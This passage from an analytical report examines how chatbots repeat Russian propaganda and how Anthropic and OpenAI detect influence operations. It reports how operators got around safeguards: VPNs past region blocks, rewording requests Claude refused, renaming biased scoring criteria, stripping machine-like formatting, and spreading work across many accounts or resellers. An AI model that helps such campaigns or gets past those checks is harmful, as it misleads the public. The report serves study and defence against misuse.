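A test made up entirely of such voids produced the highest rates. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk, commissioned an analysis of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports on 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

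GDI uses "repeated" broadly. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation, but GDI still counted the answer as a repetition. Mistral answered yes in one version and found no evidence for the claim in another.

Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all 128 answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. If the testers asked every question eight times, as they did with Mistral about Volnoye, the 128 answers would cover only 16 questions.

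NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used a less extreme selection of claims. Working with NewsGuard, NPR took 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had spread on both websites and social media. In July 2026 the testers asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each claim. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did worse. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

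| Test | Subject of the questions | Chatbots or models | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, June 2024 | 19 stories from Dougan's network | Ten | 32%, including 5% with a disclaimer |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Ten | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | Four | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims | Claude | 17% |
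| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Six | About 25%, including muddled answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude and Mistral | 70% and 71% repeated, 20% and 34% presented as true |

These figures can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because each test used different claims and defined failure differently. Using claims that nobody has debunked raises the failure rate, and so does counting answers that repeat a claim with a warning as failures. None of the tests used a random sample of real users' questions, so they can't show how often chatbots give people Russian propaganda.

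The choice of questions affects which models look best. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models ranked highest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did well, and Mistral's models were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A Claude model graded the answers, which might have favoured other Claude models, though disinformation experts checked its grading. In GDI's test of data voids, by contrast, Claude and Mistral repeated claims almost equally often but presented them differently.

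Some studies measure access to Russian media instead. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covers a Reporters Without Borders investigation that found most chatbots give users access to content from outlets under EU sanctions. That finding matters for enforcing the sanctions, but a chatbot can cite a sanctioned outlet without repeating a falsehood.

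### Which of Dougan's articles could get through

The routine rewrites are the least likely to appear in a chatbot's answers. Most retold national and international stories that real news outlets had already covered, so a search would normally find better-known sources too, and publishing thousands more rewrites would not create a data void.

A planted scandal has a better chance of reaching chatbots, because at first the campaign's own sites may be the only ones carrying it. That advantage shrinks once fact-checkers respond, as they did to nearly all the stories about Zelensky's supposed luxuries. According to NPR, Wack's research also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

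A recent American case shows that fake local news sites can still get into chatbot answers. In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that sites of unknown origin were targeting key House of Representatives races. ChatGPT included the sites in its responses, while Google's products did not promote them. The sites have no known connection to Dougan, and they had an advantage over his because a single House race gets much less coverage than the war in Ukraine. The difference between ChatGPT and Google suggests that a fake site's success depends heavily on how each company selects its sources.

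Researchers could repeat the 2024 test with today's chatbots and the stories from Dougan's 45 sites. They would need to ask each question with web search on and off, and record which pages the chatbot used. If a false claim appeared only with search on, and the answer cited one of his sites, that would be good evidence that his articles were still reaching chatbots.

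## What AI companies detected and what they can stop

Anthropic had a chance to notice Dougan before he published his articles, because Claude runs on servers that the company or its cloud partners control. It is unclear whether anyone there did. The company's latest report on misuse came out in September 2026, two months before the leak, and none of the influence operations in it matches his.

### The rules and how Anthropic enforces them

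In that report, Anthropic counts both domestic and foreign campaigns as influence operations. Its Usage Policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which usually means running accounts or websites together while passing them off as independent. An article can be part of such a scheme even if all its facts are correct. Dougan's routine rewrites probably broke the rules too, since he published them on fake local papers that concealed their Moscow operator.

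Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but a user can get around such a restriction with a VPN, a service that sends internet traffic through another country. Anthropic also blocks access from Iran, but its report describes Iranian propagandists who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open accounts.

Anthropic trains automated systems to recognise signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. Investigators then work out who is behind the activity, using public records, press reports and data from other companies. Once they have identified an operation, the company bans the accounts and adjusts its systems to detect similar activity. It often gives other companies a list of the operation's websites and social media accounts.

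Automated systems can't identify influence operations on their own, because so few accounts belong to them. Suppose a million accounts use Claude to write news-like text and 100 of them belong to influence operations. A system that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would deserve a ban.

### Nine operations, two of them Russian

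The report describes nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to judge how far a campaign has spread. A Category One campaign stays in one community on one platform. A campaign reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry it, Category Five when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Category Six when it provokes a policy response or other concrete action.

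| Operation | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign, Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | 4 |
| Production for Russian state media | 4 | Own detection | None given |
| About 70 fake news sites, French advertising agency | 1 | Own investigation | 2 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia, Turkish company | 1 | Own detection | 2 |
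| Three Iranian state institutions | 3 | Own investigation | 3 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | Own investigation | 3 |
| Campaign linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Not given | Own investigation | 2 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | 1 | Own investigation | 3 |

In the first Russian case, one person in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. The operator wrote pro-Russian and anti-French stories and told Claude to remove formatting that would make them look machine-written. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and scored their articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic linked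 the operator to Politology, a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in 2023.

The other four accounts produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, and spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service, and an employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions and scripts for live television. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views, and at least some of the broadcast material went on air. Dougan has also faced questions about a 2025 campaign against Sandu, but Anthropic does not connect him to the former Sputnik editor.

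The case most like Dougan's is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed it. One account used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The average was 127 articles per site, compared with more than 400 on Dougan's dashboard. The operators rewrote real news with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences, and the United States was one of their main targets. Unlike Dougan's sites, which consistently favoured Russia, the agency's sites changed sides depending on who was paying.

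This case shows that Anthropic can detect an operation built like Dougan's, though not necessarily quickly. The company says it stopped the network early, before it had built a real audience. But the sites were already publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards. If Claude wrote those articles, the account stayed open for at least eleven more weeks. At his stated rate, Dougan could have produced 110,000 articles in that time.

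### What Dougan's absence means

Dougan's absence from the report doesn't prove that Anthropic missed him. The report covers the cases Anthropic considered most notable and novel, so the company may have closed his accounts without writing about them. It may also have banned him without knowing who he was, since he had to hide his location and could have registered under another name. He might have used Claude only before December 2025 or after August 2026. If he used it through a cloud company, that company may have held the records Anthropic would have needed.

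Still, his absence is weak evidence that Anthropic had not identified him by August. He was under EU sanctions and researchers had been writing about him for almost three years, so a company choosing its most notable cases would have had good reason to include him.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic or Alibaba closed any of Dougan's accounts, or when. A ban in 2025 would be evidence that the company's detection worked, but a ban after November 10, 2026 could be a response to the leak. Providers normally email customers whose accounts they suspend, so the archive may contain a notice if Dougan registered with an address whose mailbox the hackers copied.

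### OpenAI's "false front" operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators controlled a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of its published material.

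The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, but also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a news site's summary. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. OpenAI banned both groups of accounts and gave information to the authorities.

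OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Anthropic's highest rating was Category Four, for a campaign that aired daily on the radio. These ratings measure how far a whole campaign spread, so they are little guide to what the AI contributed. People wrote much of the material in the Russian operation, for example. Storm-1516 might also reach Category Five, because prominent American politicians repeated its stories. Dougan's routine articles would probably stay in Category One or Two.

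The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of what the operators thought they had achieved, though people writing to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. According to an NPR report cited in Bot Mutiny, the operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories. Investigators can check that claim by finding the stories, but it is harder to show that the operation caused outlets to run them.

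A provider may also see only a small part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI found 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content. Closing the accounts therefore did not affect the articles, and the operators could keep copying without AI.

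### Operations that never appear in a report

Companies can report only the operations they catch, and they choose which of those to describe. Anthropic concludes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, and the studies of Dougan's sites suggest the same about his routine articles. But Anthropic's sample is biased towards that conclusion, because operations the company stops early have had little time to find readers.

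Careless operators are also easier to catch, and so more likely to appear in the report. The Iranians repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation called the program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

The companies also benefit from these reports, because a long list of bans makes their detection look effective and stories of foreign misuse can help them in debates over regulation. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, since Anthropic states in several cases what it could not confirm, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people in the Central African case.

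The reports can't show what share of operations the companies catch, because they include no count of the ones that go undetected. Leaks and outside investigations could help estimate that share. If outsiders independently exposed 20 operations that had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 15 of them, a rough estimate of its detection rate would be 75%. Dougan's operation would be only one case in such a sample.

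### Ordinary requests from hidden users

Even a detailed prompt for a fake news site can look innocent. A legitimate publisher might also want the fixed format, exact lengths and three or four links per article that the French agency's prompts specified. An instruction to favour one party could come from an openly partisan website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends looking at patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges with a model.

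Dougan's standing rules should have created a pattern, because his program would have sent the same pro-Russian instructions repeatedly. Anthropic found other operations that reused their instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. But if he used Claude only for neutral rewriting and added the slant with a private model, Anthropic would have seen little suspicious activity.

An operator can also spread the work over many accounts. In an extreme case reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026, or about 1,160 per account. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If Dougan had sent 1,160 requests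 a month from each account, he would have needed 37 accounts for 43,000 articles. One person could manage that many, since the Bangladeshi operator was running 29.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba deserve some caution. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts to the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is five times as many exchanges as in its other count, from a seventh as many accounts, so the two counts may cover different activity. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about this accusation. The dispute is unrelated to Dougan, but it makes the two companies less likely to share information about a customer they have in common.

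Resellers make it even harder to identify a user, because the provider sees the reseller's account, which may combine requests from many customers. Thieves can also hide behind someone else's account. In one criminal case, Anthropic found that attackers had used a stolen API key (the code that gives a program access to an account) for about three weeks. Their requests would have appeared to come from the victim.

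One group of resellers offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up. If Dougan had bought access from a seller like this, Claude's name would appear in his files even though another model had written the articles. Nothing suggests that he did, but only Anthropic's records could rule it out.

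### After a ban

Operators often come back or move to another company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. The campaign was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The Kenyan case in Anthropic's report began with a tip from OpenAI about somebody who kept returning to ChatGPT. Sharing information between companies helps in such cases, but only if the next company acts on it.

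An operator can also stop using hosted models. Dougan had already run open-weight models on private servers, so he could have gone back to doing that if he had lost access to Claude. At his stated rate, renting a graphics processor would have cost only about $380 a month more than using Claude Sonnet 4.5 at list prices. The articles might have been worse and the program less reliable, but rewriting a short news story is not a hard task for a model.

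A ban still makes work for the operator, who has to find new accounts, phone numbers and ways to pay, and then adapt the program to another model. A delay of a few days could matter just before an election, but it would make little difference to a site that publishes all year. Material finished before a ban can also keep appearing. The Bangladeshi operator scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead, so the channels could have kept publishing after Anthropic closed the accounts.

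The evidence investigators collect before a ban can be more useful than the ban. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account and published an identifier from their shared hosting setup, which hosting companies and social media platforms can use to look for the rest of the network. A provider that could see Dougan's prompts might likewise have connected many more of his sites at once than the dozen Recorded Future first identified.

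Investigators have a reason to wait before closing an account, since they can no longer see what its owner is doing once it is closed. For routine articles with few readers, a few weeks' delay would probably do little harm. A delay could be dangerous in a case like the Central African one, where the operator forged government documents and tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

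Claude refused that last request, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff scores, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The Malaysian operators also reworded requests that Claude had refused. Refusals blocked some of the worst material, but both operations continued until Anthropic closed the accounts.

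### The arguments over identity checks

Providers could require proof of identity before giving anyone access to a hosted model. This would make it much harder to open dozens of accounts or to return after a ban under a new email address. Providers could also check customers' names against sanctions lists, which have included Dougan's since 2025. Resellers would have to identify their own customers, as banks do, or people could still easily avoid the checks by buying access through them.

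But many operators could pass these checks. LKM Company is a working advertising agency, and the Malaysian platform came from BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. Both companies could presumably have supplied genuine documents. Dougan had friends in Moscow and abroad, and one of them might have registered for him. The checks also wouldn't affect models that people run privately.

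Collecting AI users' real names would carry risks for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and journalists. Anthropic's report describes Chinese and Iranian operators using Claude to monitor exiles and opponents, so a list of users' names would interest the governments of both countries. Such lists are also hard to protect. In one of the report's Russian espionage cases, hackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

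Another question is who decides what counts as manipulation. An Associated Press story about Anthropic's report, carried by WDBO, includes an objection to value judgments made "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Identity checks would make mistaken bans more harmful, because a ban would follow a person rather than an email address. Publishing the evidence and allowing appeals would help, although operators could also learn from detailed evidence what to avoid.

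Identity checks are easiest to justify for resellers and customers who send requests in bulk, because most ordinary users would never have to show identification. But it is hard to decide how many requests should trigger a check. If Dougan produced about 3,300 articles a month, three accounts with 1,160 requests each would have been enough. If the threshold were low enough to catch him, many small businesses would also have to provide identity documents.
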